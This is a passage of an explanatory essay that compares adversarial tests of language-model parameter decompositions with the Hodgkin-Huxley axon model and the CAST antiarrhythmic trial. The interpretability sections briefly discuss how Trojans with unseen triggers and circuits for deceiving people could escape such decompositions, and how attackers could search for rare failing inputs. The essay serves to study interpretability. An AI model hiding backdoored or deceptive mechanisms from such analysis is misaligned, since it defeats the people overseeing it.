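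The six parts look like an excellent explanation, and they outperform the full model, as the isolated name circuit did. But when an adversary could choose which of the remaining parts to keep, four steps of search brought the probability of "her" below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the parts that promote other words. A set of 14 parts, found with random removals, failed just as badly.

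When the researchers included an adversary in the search, they got a set of 150 parts. Under adversarial removal, this set gave "her" a probability of 0.443. That is much closer to the full model's 0.586 but still too low, so even this set is probably missing something.

A second example suggests that testing against an adversary is useful, even though nobody runs a model with a malicious selection of its parts missing. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.547, and the adversarial search found 158 parts behind this prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the parts through which one attention layer produces its output. In the full model, this cut the probability to 0.015, so the layer is essential to the prediction. When they ran the 158 parts on their own and made the same removal, the probability stayed at about 1, as if the layer did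 nothing. When an adversary instead chose which of the other parts to leave out, the probability after the same removal was 0.021, close to the full model's result.

In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that this casts some doubt on most of the circuits that other methods have found, since those methods rarely use an adversary. The doubt is reasonable when people present a circuit as everything a model does on a task. It matters less if they only want to know what makes "her" likely. The six parts may well be the better explanation for that purpose, because a person can follow them, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150.

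### Why complete robustness is too strict

An adversary with unlimited freedom would also reject good explanations. When a network stores many circuits in superposition, the ones it is not using still add a little noise to the result. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to a word's score, with unrelated signs. Most of the noise cancels, and the typical size of the total is

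$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = 0.1.$$

An adversary can remove the circuits that are negative and keep the 5,000 or so that are positive. The total is then

$$5{,}000 \times 0.001 = 5.$$

If the right word leads by 1, the ordinary noise won't change the answer, but the adversary easily can. To pass a completely strict test, an explanation would have to mark thousands of these circuits as important for every text, even though the model barely uses them. It would then be too long for anyone to learn much from it about how the model gets its answer.

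Bushnaq and colleagues' remedy is to make the adversary use one set of removals for many texts. The sign of a circuit's noise varies from text to text, so a selection that is all positive on one text is close to a random mixture on the next. With 128 texts, the adversary's best strategy in this example is to keep each circuit whose noise is positive more often than negative. If the signs are independent, the average push per text is about

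$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.001}{\sqrt{2\pi \times 128}} \approx 0.35,$$

compared with 5 when the adversary can tailor its removals to a single text. A serious defect in the split does not shrink in this way. In the lookup table, for instance, keeping the extra parts spoils the output on nearly every example at once.

Training follows this remedy only loosely. Each of the 64 places in a batch of texts has its own set of removals, which carries over to the next batch, so each set is applied to different texts over time. The researchers call this efficient but not principled, because the adversary could get stuck with a poor selection during training. When they evaluate the finished split, they start a new search for each batch and apply the same removals to all its texts.

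### How well the split held up

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and the researchers split about 28 million of them. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 are in use. The model needs an average of 205 parts at each word position, and running it with only those raises its prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, roughly the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

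The adversarial evaluation used 128 texts and removed only parts, or fractions of parts, that should make no difference.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the full model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.2, so removing supposedly unimportant parts did about 60% as much damage after 320 steps. They describe the split as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more.

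Some of this damage may come from finely tuned noise, which a good explanation could ignore, and some from real faults in the split. The figures don't show how much comes from each. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a substantially more robust split is possible, so they evidently don't attribute all of the damage to noise.

The network that estimates importances is another weak point. Going by the dimensions in the paper, it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Anyone who wants to know why a part matters for one text and not another has to rely on this larger network, which nobody has split into parts.

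Researchers also disagree about whether the removal test produces useful parts in bigger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied adversarial parameter decomposition to one weight matrix from each of three language models. They gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one text from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out, which guessing would get right 20% of the time.

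| Model | Adversarial decomposition | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Their own method ties each part to a feature of the model's internal activity. They tried adding the ablation losses, found mixed or negative effects, and left the losses out. They also removed parts to change one chosen feature, and measured how far the effect stayed confined to that feature. In Qwen-3-8B, removing parts found by their method was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random parts. Removing parts found by adversarial decomposition was slightly less well targeted than removing random parts.

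These results come from the developers of a competing method, who split one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues split a whole model. In their own odd-one-out test, Bushnaq and colleagues found their parts about as coherent as those of standard methods, once they ignored very low importances. Cao and colleagues tried the same adjustment, but scores on the larger models stayed close to chance. A part can also be active on an easily recognisable set of texts without the model depending on it, and the odd-one-out score does not measure whether it is safe to remove the other parts.

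### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to this question. As a practical approach, they suggest considering which removals someone might want to make, and on which inputs. For example, an engineer might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the parts it needs only for biology. That choice of parts doesn't depend on the noise on an unrelated sentence, so it is very unlikely to match one of the damaging combinations. If it does match one on a few inputs, the edited model will still behave as expected on the rest.

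The researchers made a small edit by hand, on a task they picked because it looked easy. One part of the model is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed this part's output so that the model would continue with "o" and make a surprised face. The edit worked. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects, but fine-tuning on only ten examples disrupted the model's behaviour on the rest of the data more than the manual edit did.

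The practical answer seems right for an editor who cares about typical behaviour. It is much less reassuring for someone who cares about rare inputs, because the adversarial loss takes a maximum over removals but an average over texts. Suppose that removing the biology parts is harmless except on one text in 100,000, where it does as much damage as setting every matrix to zero. That text adds only about 0.0007 to the average divergence, and a search over 128 texts would almost certainly miss it. Sharing removals across texts makes this worse, because it is meant to stop the adversary from exploiting peculiarities of a single text. If the engineer then releases the edited model, an attacker can search for that text.

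If language models are open to the kind of attack that Gorton and Lewis describe in image classifiers, an attacker who controls the input could also make the noise from unused circuits add up without removing anything. Nobody could foresee such an attack from an explanation that leaves out those circuits. Running the model on the attacking text might change the importance estimates, but the network that produces them was trained on ordinary texts, and the attacker would already have found the failure.

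The explanation can also leave out a mechanism that the model rarely uses. Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. A part that matters at one word position in ten million would fall below this threshold, even though it would matter at some 1,300 of the roughly 13 billion positions covered in training. A Trojan is a harder case still if its trigger never appears in the training texts. The weights behind it must be somewhere in the sum, but nothing in training would group them into a part of their own, so they could end up in the remainder.

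A commenter on the announcement had the opposite concern, that the circuits most worth finding, such as ones for deceiving people, might be active on a large share of words, while the method seems to rely on parts that are active on few. One of the researchers replied that the method had found the pair of parts for attending to recent words, which is in use almost everywhere. The researcher conceded that the method would have trouble separating several circuits that are all in constant use.

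Reading the parts can sometimes suggest where a model might go wrong. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the sentence about the princess using the six parts they had found for "The prince lost his crown", the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may default to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. If so, it should tend to choose "his" after female titles it barely knows. However, this prediction rests on a small set of parts that fails the adversarial test.

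Another pair of parts connects verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it", apparently to recognise phrases like "it is". But the pair often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. The researchers did not check whether these false connections lead to wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether knowing about the parts would help anyone find inputs on which the model fails.

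## The squid nerve fibre and the pulse that silences it

People who find the adversarial standard too strict can point to one of the most admired explanations in biology. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, gave equations for the electrical impulses that travel along a squid's nerve fibre. The work won them a Nobel Prize in 1963. According to *Spark or Sound*, a 2026 paper on rival theories of the nerve impulse, some call their model "the most important model in all of the physiological literature". It took until 1979 for another researcher, Best, to show that the equations imply a strange failure, in which one brief pulse of current can silence a fibre that is firing repeatedly.

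### How a nerve impulse works

A nerve fibre, or axon, is a tube of membrane with salty fluid inside and outside. There is more sodium outside and more potassium inside, and at rest the inside is electrically negative. During an impulse, the voltage inside rises by about 100 millivolts (mV) and falls back within a few milliseconds.

A small rise in voltage makes the membrane more permeable to sodium. Sodium ions, which are positive, flow in and raise the voltage further, so still more sodium enters. Two slower changes then end the impulse. The membrane closes to sodium again, although the voltage is still high, and it opens to potassium, which flows out and brings the voltage down. Both changes take time to wear off, and until they do, a second stimulus produces a weak impulse or none.

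Hodgkin and Huxley turned this into an equation for $V$, the voltage inside the axon measured from its resting level. In the sign convention that physiologists use today, it is

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{\mathrm{Na}}\,m^3h\,(V-V_{\mathrm{Na}}) - g_{\mathrm{K}}\,n^4\,(V-V_{\mathrm{K}}) - g_{\mathrm{L}}\,(V-V_{\mathrm{L}}).$$

Here $C$ is the charge the membrane stores per unit of voltage, and $I$ is any current an experimenter adds. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak of other ions. Each depends on how easily the ions can cross and on how far the voltage is from the level at which their flow would stop. That level is 115 mV above rest for sodium and 12 mV below rest for potassium, so letting sodium through raises the voltage and letting potassium through lowers it.

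The quantities $m$, $h$ and $n$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how open the membrane is. For potassium,

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n(V)\,(1-n) - \beta_n(V)\,n,$$

where the rates $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ depend only on the voltage. If an experimenter raises the voltage by 25 mV and holds it there, $n$ climbs from 0.32 to 0.68 over several milliseconds. Its fourth power climbs from 0.01 to 0.21, so potassium crosses about twenty times as easily as before. The equations for $m$ and $h$ have the same form. When the voltage rises, $m$ increases quickly and lets sodium in, while $h$ falls more slowly and shuts it out.

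### From fixed voltages to a moving impulse

During a natural impulse, voltage and permeability change each other, which makes it hard to measure either effect separately. Hodgkin and Huxley avoided this problem with the voltage clamp, which, as *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* explains, suddenly changes the voltage across an isolated axon and then holds it constant. The current at each fixed voltage shows how the permeability changes over time. Comparing axons in ordinary sea water with axons in sea water that contained choline instead of sodium helped separate the sodium current from the potassium current.

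Hodgkin and Huxley analysed currents in one axon at twelve voltages, from 6 to 109 mV above rest. They chose the rates that best fitted each curve, pooled the results from several axons, and found simple formulas for how the rates depend on voltage. They used the fourth power of $n$, although a fifth or sixth power would have matched the initial delay in the potassium current better, because they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication. *Enhancing the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2015) notes that Cole and Moore, who provided the first independent confirmation of the equations, found that a sixth power fitted best.

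Hodgkin and Huxley then let the voltage vary and calculated how a free axon should behave, without adjusting anything to improve the match. The travelling impulse was especially laborious because its equation includes its speed, which they didn't know in advance. They guessed a speed and worked through the impulse in steps as short as a hundredth of a millisecond. After a wrong guess, the calculated voltage ran off towards plus or minus infinity, and only the right one brought it back to rest. This gave a constant $K$ of 10,470 per second. For a fibre of radius $a$, whose internal fluid has resistance $R$, the speed is

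$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{K a}{2RC}} = \sqrt{\frac{10{,}470 \times 0.0238}{2 \times 35.4 \times 10^{-6}}} \approx 1{,}880 \text{ cm/s},$$

or 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed in the same fibre was 21.2 metres per second, so the prediction was about 11% too low.

Other predictions were also close. The calculated threshold for an impulse was about 6 mV above rest, and the measured one about 8 mV. The equations also reproduced the seemingly paradoxical way an axon fires when a current stops holding its voltage below rest. In the model, the current lowers the potassium permeability and makes more of the sodium permeability available. Both effects briefly outlast the current, so when the voltage returns to rest, sodium flows in faster than potassium flows out.

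These successes are impressive because researchers studied axons held at fixed voltages but predicted the behaviour of axons whose voltage was free to change. None of the circuits researchers have found in GPT-2 has predicted behaviour under conditions so different from those in which they found it.

Hodgkin and Huxley also noted that their model covered only short-term responses in the isolated giant axon of the squid. It left out whatever removes the sodium an axon gains and replaces the potassium it loses, so a fibre that obeyed the equations would gradually run down, as an isolated axon does. The calculated impulse had too sharp a peak, which they traced to the missing delay in the potassium current. The calculated exchange of potassium with the surroundings was also too large, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

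### Two stable states

A steady current can make the model fire repeatedly. With the original constants, this begins at a little over 6 microamperes per square centimetre of membrane, but the model can also remain at rest under the same current until it reaches nearly 10. In *Entrainment and chaos in a pulse-driven Hodgkin-Huxley oscillator*, Lin (2005) describes how, as the current increases, a stable cycle of firing appears while the resting state is still stable. The resting state becomes unstable only at a larger current. Between these two currents, the model axon's recent history determines whether it fires.

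A pendulum clock is similar. It keeps running once somebody sets the pendulum swinging, but it won't start on its own. A push of the right strength at the right moment will stop it, while other pushes only make it a little fast or slow.

A simplified oscillator shows why both size and timing matter. Imagine a point circling a centre at a steady rate, at a distance $r$ that changes according to

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -r(1-r)(2-r).$$

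If $r$ is less than 1, it shrinks to 0, which represents rest. If $r$ is greater than 1, it settles at 2, which represents repetitive firing. If a pulse moves the point left by 2 when it is at the far right of its circle, the point lands exactly at the centre, and any move between 1 and 3 brings it close enough for the firing to die away. A move of 4 carries it to the far left, where it continues circling half a cycle out of step. When the point is at the top, any move to the left takes it farther from the centre. Pulses to the left can therefore stop the firing during only a sixth of the cycle, and pulses to the right can stop it during the opposite sixth.

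The squid model has four changing quantities instead of two, but the principle is the same. A brief pulse changes $V$ almost at once, while $m$, $h$ and $n$ take time to respond. If the new voltage and the old values of the other three together lead to rest, the fibre stops firing and doesn't restart, even though the steady current continues.

*Computing the Vulnerable Phase in a 2D Discrete Model*, by Calitoiu, Oommen and Nussbaum, recounts the history of the idea. In 1971 Teorell predicted that a pulse could silence a simpler model of a sensory cell, and Winfree, whose research began with fibrillation of the heart, anticipated similar effects in biological rhythms generally. Best later calculated that a well-timed instantaneous pulse would stop the Hodgkin-Huxley model from firing, and Rinzel reached the same result independently.

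### The test in real axons

In 1980, Guttman, Lewis and Rinzel tried it on squid axons. They bathed each axon in artificial sea water with little calcium and kept the voltage uniform along the part they were studying. They found the smallest steady current that would make the axon fire repeatedly, then applied a slightly larger one for about 30 milliseconds. During the firing they added pulses lasting 0.15 milliseconds, varying their size and timing within the cycle.

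Calitoiu and colleagues report that some of the pulses stopped the firing. A pulse could do this by either raising or lowering the voltage, provided it had the right size and timing. After the firing stopped, the voltage wobbled less and less as it approached a steady level. After other pulses, the axon resumed firing at its old frequency but with its timing shifted. The equations predict both outcomes. Each steady current lasted only about 30 milliseconds, so the experiment couldn't show how long the silence would have continued, but the shrinking wobble is good evidence that the axon was approaching a stable resting state.

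The experimenters needed the low-calcium water to make the squid axon fire repeatedly. *Optimal Stimulus Shapes for Neuronal Excitation* reports that the model is excellent for brief pulses, but that for long ones it predicts repetitive firing over a large range of currents, whereas the real axon in normal conditions fires exactly once, however strong or long the current is. Some earlier observations had suggested that it could fire repeatedly, but Best may have predicted how to interrupt a behaviour that an ordinary squid axon doesn't have.

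The model's incorrect prediction of repetitive firing falls within its stated scope, because a current lasting tens of milliseconds through an isolated squid axon is the kind of condition Hodgkin and Huxley said they covered. They had calculated responses to short shocks and to weak steady currents, but not to a steady current strong enough to cause repeated firing. The mistake is fairly easy to repair. According to *Optimal Stimulus Shapes for Neuronal Excitation*, changing one parameter in the equation for $n$ accounts for the difference. In a later review, Clay reports that several revisions, including one for potassium build-up, largely remove the model's discrepancies with real axons.

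The experiment is thus better evidence for the two stable states than for the exact equations. *Persistent Interruption in Parvalbumin-Positive Inhibitory Interneurons* (Upchurch, Knowlton and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence for two stable states, from cells in the mouse hippocampus that inhibit their neighbours. Of 35 such cells, 34 could not fire steadily below a certain frequency, which is typical of cells with two stable states. In a model of these cells, a brief reduction in the input current stopped the firing, and the cell stayed silent for hundreds of milliseconds after the current had recovered. Experiments had already shown this in real cells.

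The silence may even be useful to the brain, though an engineer who wanted steady firing would call it a failure. In the earlier experiments, it tripled the firing rate of the cells that these interneurons normally restrain, and Upchurch and colleagues suggest that this could help the brain hold information in memory.

Upchurch and colleagues also found that two stable states are not always enough to keep a cell silent. In a model of similar cells from another brain region, a pulse could stop the firing, but the silence was robust to noise only when a slowly changing potassium current was present. The original squid equations include neither random noise nor this current, so a silence that would last indefinitely in the equations could be short in a real cell.

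### Whether the delay counts against the model

For 27 years, physiologists used and admired the model without knowing that it implied the silencing pulse. Best found this consequence in 1979 without adding anything to the explanation itself. It would be odd to say that Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations did not explain the nerve impulse until then. This case counts strongly against the adversarial standard if the standard requires people to have already found the rare failures.

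The standard could instead require only that an explanation make it possible to find rare failures. The model met that requirement from the beginning, at least for this failure. Searching it by hand was slow, and Hodgkin and Huxley stopped some calculations halfway down the falling side of the impulse, partly because of the labour. But the equations were precise enough for somebody to search eventually. The description in words, with sodium flowing in and potassium flowing out, is true of every impulse and doesn't show that a pulse could end the firing. If Hodgkin and Huxley had stopped at that description, Best would have had no equations to calculate with. Similarly, the three-step rule for GPT-2's name circuit is much less useful for finding errors than a detailed account of what each head receives.

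A perfectly precise model is not necessarily an explanation, though. Anyone can search a copy of GPT-2 for failures, but nobody would call the copy an explanation. Interpretability researchers begin with an exact description of their system, which is what Hodgkin and Huxley were trying to obtain for theirs. The squid model is more than a substitute for the axon because it has only four variables, and people can see why the pulse works and when it will not. At the current Lin used in most of the 2005 study, about 14 microamperes per square centimetre, the resting state is unstable, so a silenced axon would start firing again after the slightest disturbance. With the model, people can therefore meet the demand to say when a failure can occur, not only to produce an example.

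The case also shows that people can predict a failure without knowing the physical mechanism behind it. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles had all moved into position, but they warned that this was unlikely to be correct and that the success of their equations was no evidence for it. They thought very different equations would probably have worked as well. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that their papers never mention ion channels, the pores through which the currents flow. Best did not need to know about them to predict the failure. Successfully predicting a failure is therefore good evidence that someone understands how the currents interact, but weak evidence about what carries them.

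Researchers still dispute whether the model is complete even as an account of the impulse. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* examines the common view that the model represents the impulse completely and accurately. The model treats the impulse as purely electrical, while some rival theories treat it as partly mechanical, like a sound wave. If the impulse is partly mechanical, the equations leave that part out, but they could still correctly predict when a pulse of current will stop the firing.

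### A microchip as a test animal

Neuroscientists disagree about how much understanding partial accounts provide. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular methods of analysing brain data to a classic computer chip. Engineers understand the chip at every level, so the methods' results can be checked against a known answer, which nobody has for a brain.

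Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether it could still run each of three video games. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. Each of these performs a simple operation that many programs could use, but somebody who knew nothing about chips might conclude that they were specialised for that game. Overall, the methods found interesting patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip organises its processing. The test is a form of ablation with a studied distribution of just three games, so researchers who look for circuits in language models could also mistake a general component for a specialised one.

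A neuroscientist could reply that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers design chips so that every transistor does an exact job, and removing one often stops everything, whereas a brain usually tolerates the loss of a cell. Methods that fail on the chip might work better on brains, which they were developed to study. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the methods do work better on brains, and Jonas and Kording complained that nobody can check whether they do.

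Another reply is that the study tested whether large datasets and clever analysis would produce understanding by themselves. Hodgkin and Huxley, by contrast, had ideas about which ions carried the current and an experiment that let them measure each current separately. Their success suggests that the fault lies with particular methods, not with every explanation that covers only part of a system.

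*Control of organ size*, a commentary on theory in biology, defends incomplete accounts more generally. It calls the Hodgkin-Huxley model a gold standard, rarely reached in biology, because the model made accurate predictions with every parameter fixed by experiment. Experiments seldom provide everything a theory needs, and the commentary argues that even a theory without specific predictions can be a useful direction for research. That is a good reason to value partial accounts, but a theory can be useful to researchers before it gives them much understanding. Jonas and Kording also set a less demanding test than predicting a rare failure, and the methods they tried could not explain even how the chip normally works.

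## Heart drugs that corrected ordinary beats and raised deaths

The 27-year delay in finding the squid model's silencing pulse harmed nobody, but in the 1980s some heart patients died because their doctors prescribed drugs based on an account of common heartbeats to prevent rare deaths. The drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress a kind of extra heartbeat that is more frequent in people who later die after a heart attack. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether suppressing these beats would prevent the deaths. Patients on the two drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

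### Extra beats and sudden death

A heartbeat is a wave of electrical activity that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. Each muscle cell fires somewhat like a squid axon, then needs time to recover. A premature ventricular beat is an early beat that starts in the ventricles, the two large pumping chambers, instead of in the heart's natural pacemaker. *Premature ventricular contractions* (Scorza and Santangeli, 2026) cites a study of 101 people with normal hearts in which 24-hour recordings detected such beats in about 40%.

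The most common cause is re-entry. A heart attack leaves a scar, and the wave travels slowly through it. By the time the wave comes out, the healthy muscle on the other side may have recovered from the normal beat, in which case the wave sets it off again. If this happens once, it causes an extra beat. If the wave keeps circling, it can drive the ventricles very fast or break up into ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers and pumps no blood.

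It was therefore plausible that an extra beat could start a lethal rhythm, and statistics supported the idea. Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982), in *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, analysed 24-hour recordings from 430 people who had survived at least two weeks after a heart attack. The 26% who had ten or more extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as the rest. Many of this group also had weaker hearts, but the extra beats predicted death even after the researchers allowed for other risk factors. Drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias. Bigger and colleagues added that no definitive trial had yet shown whether controlling them would reduce deaths.

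Someone with ten extra beats an hour has about 88,000 in a year, and at most one of them is fatal. Nearly all the extra beats doctors could observe were therefore harmless.

### What the drugs do to ordinary beats

Encainide and flecainide block the channels through which sodium enters heart cells. This makes the cells harder to trigger and slows the electrical wave that spreads through the heart, so a weak early impulse is more likely to die out.

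The evidence that flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats is very good. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* (Tamargo, Le Heuzey and Mabo, 2015) reviews an experiment in which doctors gradually lowered the dose over 12 days. At the highest blood levels, between 413 and 789 nanograms per millilitre, the drug removed more than 95% of the extra beats. Below about 230, it removed less than 70%. Because the beats returned as the drug level fell, chance is unlikely to explain the suppression.

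A pilot study compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) reports that encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed extra beats better than the placebo did. Within a year, 19% of the placebo patients had died or had another serious event, such as heart failure, that a doctor could have blamed on a drug. In patients this ill, harm from a drug would be hard to recognise without a comparison group.

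The pilot study, with about 100 patients per treatment, was also too small to detect the danger. At the death rates CAST later found, about eight patients would have died on a drug and three on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### The trial

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes a trial in patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour on a recording of 18 hours or more, with no symptoms or only mild ones. Their hearts also had to pump out less than a certain share of their blood at each beat. Every patient first tried the drugs openly. Those who tolerated a drug that cut their extra beats by at least 80%, and short runs of such beats by at least 90%, entered the main trial. They were then randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

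By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first stage, and the drugs had suppressed extra beats well enough in 1,727 of them. Selecting these patients made CAST a direct test of whether suppressing extra beats improved survival, because a failure to suppress them could not explain poor results among the treated patients.

The selection also favoured healthier people. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that death or cardiac arrest occurred in 8.5% of the 318 patients who survived the first stage but did not continue, compared with 4% of the 942 who continued and received a placebo. The patients who did not continue were older and had weaker hearts. A doctor who compared patients whose extra beats had disappeared with those whose extra beats had not could easily have concluded that suppression saves lives.

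The table combines figures from the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) with the final totals given by Journal Watch (1991). Doctors had followed the patients for an average of ten months.

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
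| All deaths, 1991 | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The investigators stopped giving both drugs. In the final count, arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo, so abnormal rhythms did not account for all the extra deaths.

The trial continued with moricizine, and the investigators stopped that part early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and little prospect of a long-term benefit. The investigators could detect the early excess because they had added a placebo group to the first stage. The original design had no placebo group at that stage, so it could not have shown whether encainide and flecainide also killed people in their first days of use.

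Drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that the data contained no indication of the danger, and credit the randomised comparison with placebo for revealing it. Doctors knew that such drugs sometimes cause arrhythmias but thought the risk was low in patients like these.

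### How a drug can remove the trigger and make it deadlier

Let $N$ be the number of extra beats a patient has and $q$ the chance that any one of them starts a lethal rhythm. The expected number of lethal rhythms is then $Nq$. The recordings measured $N$ and gave no information about $q$. If a drug cuts $N$ to a fifth but lethal rhythms become 3.6 times as common, as arrhythmic deaths and arrests did in 1989, then

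$$\frac{q_{\text{drug}}}{q_{\text{placebo}}} = \frac{3.6}{0.2} = 18.$$

This figure is rough. It assumes that every lethal rhythm starts with an extra beat and that patients on placebo had as many extra beats as before, although in the pilot study theirs became less frequent too. But it shows how much more dangerous each remaining beat would have to become to outweigh an 80% reduction in extra beats.

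Slower conduction could have this effect. A wave can keep circling only if the muscle ahead of it has recovered by the time it arrives. For a loop of length $L$, a wave of speed $v$ and a recovery time $T$, this requires

$$\frac{L}{v} > T.$$

If recovery takes a quarter of a second, a wave moving at 70 centimetres per second needs a loop of more than 17.5 centimetres, which is hard to fit into a heart. At 40 centimetres per second, 10 centimetres is enough.

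For a wave to circle, it must also be blocked in one direction only. An extra beat has to arrive when one patch of muscle has not recovered but the muscle around it has. The wave goes round the patch and, if the patch has recovered by then, comes back through it from the far side. The more unevenly the muscle recovers, the longer the period in which an extra beat can start this circling.

*Electrophysiological and anatomical factors determine arrhythmic risk in acute myocardial ischaemia* (Martinez-Navarro, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) simulated both effects in a human heart during ischaemia, when part of the muscle is short of blood. The table gives results from simulated fibres. The last column is the difference in recovery time between ischaemic and healthy muscle.

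| Sodium current | Wave speed in ischaemic muscle | Difference in recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.9 cm/s | 50 ms |
| 25% blocked | 38.7 cm/s | 140 ms |
| 50% blocked | 30.8 cm/s | 330 ms |

The drug has a modest effect on speed but makes recovery much more uneven. In the whole heart, an extra beat starting at one site in the left ventricle could set off re-entry if it arrived within a 40-millisecond window. Blocking a quarter of the sodium current lengthened that window by 15 to 20 milliseconds. The same block made almost no difference at a site near the top of the wall between the ventricles. Even blocking half the current hardly changed the simulated electrocardiogram (ECG), the standard recording from electrodes on the skin, so a doctor checking it might have seen no cause for concern.

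These simulations show how the drug could kill, but they do not reproduce the trial. Martinez-Navarro and colleagues chose a 25% block to represent flecainide at five times its highest normal concentration. At the highest normal concentration, their formula gives a block of only 1.6%.

Tamargo and colleagues describe a study in which flecainide provoked arrhythmias in dogs with acute ischaemia at a typical concentration of 0.75 micromoles per litre, which is within the normal range for treatment. Dogs whose heart attacks were three days old needed about 20 times as much. The arrhythmia was generally fibrillation in the dogs with acute ischaemia and a more regular fast rhythm in the others.

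The trial's own data also suggest that ischaemia was involved. Counting only each patient's first event, 131 patients on the drugs and 129 on placebo had a new heart attack, new or worse chest pain, or a cardiac death or arrest. But that first event was death or arrest for 55 patients on the drugs and only 17 on placebo. The drugs seem to have made episodes fatal that patients would otherwise have survived. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients whose earlier heart attack had not left a Q wave, a particular mark on the ECG, and by 1.7 in the others. Heart attacks without a Q wave tend to leave more living muscle that can become short of blood again.

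The mechanism is still partly unexplained. Packer, Munger and colleagues (1997) point out in *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that animal experiments had not consistently produced rhythms malignant enough to account for the deaths. The usual explanation also left unclear why patients who took beta-blockers, which reduce the effect of adrenaline, seemed to fare better. Packer and colleagues suggest that adrenaline reverses flecainide's effect in healthy muscle but strengthens it in damaged muscle, which would make conduction even more uneven.

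### Where the inference failed

Doctors were right that the drugs suppress extra beats and that patients with many extra beats are more likely to die. They wrongly inferred that suppressing the beats with these drugs would keep patients alive.

Scorza and Santangeli think CAST reinforces the view that extra beats are markers of heart disease and do not themselves contribute to deaths. They also report that suppressing the beats in people with damaged hearts has not improved survival in any trial. This is reasonable evidence, but CAST cannot settle the question, because a drug that removed one real cause of death and introduced a larger one would also raise total deaths.

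The account of extra beats was more limited than wrong. The distribution it studied was roughly one day of each patient's heartbeats. About 21% of the patients in CAST had one of the events counted above within a year, so a recording made on a random day had about one chance in 1,700 of including that patient's first event. The recordings therefore mostly showed hearts in their usual condition. Bigger and colleagues claimed only what such recordings could support. Anyone who prescribed the drugs to prevent sudden death was also making a claim about the other days, and could not fairly appeal to the account's narrower scope when patients died.

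This case supports part of the adversarial standard. If people offer an explanation as a way to prevent rare failures, somebody has to test it on those failures as well as on common events. CAST did this with a large behavioural comparison, of the kind Potts recommends for language models, and showed that the drugs were dangerous even though nobody understood why.

A better account of the mechanism might have given a warning, because the sodium block that suppresses extra beats also makes conduction uneven. Similarly, GPT-2's errors on names mostly pass through the same heads as its right answers. *A computational model to predict the effects of class I anti-arrhythmic drugs* (Moreno, Zhu and colleagues, 2011) presented a model that predicted the concentrations at which flecainide makes arrhythmias worse, and experiments on rabbit hearts matched its predictions. According to Scientific American's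 *Virtual Ventricle*, flecainide had the intended effect on single simulated cells and caused an arrhythmia only in the simulated whole heart. But the model came two decades after the trial, and Colleen Clancy, one of the researchers, said that without the trial's data they would not have known whether it was behaving properly.

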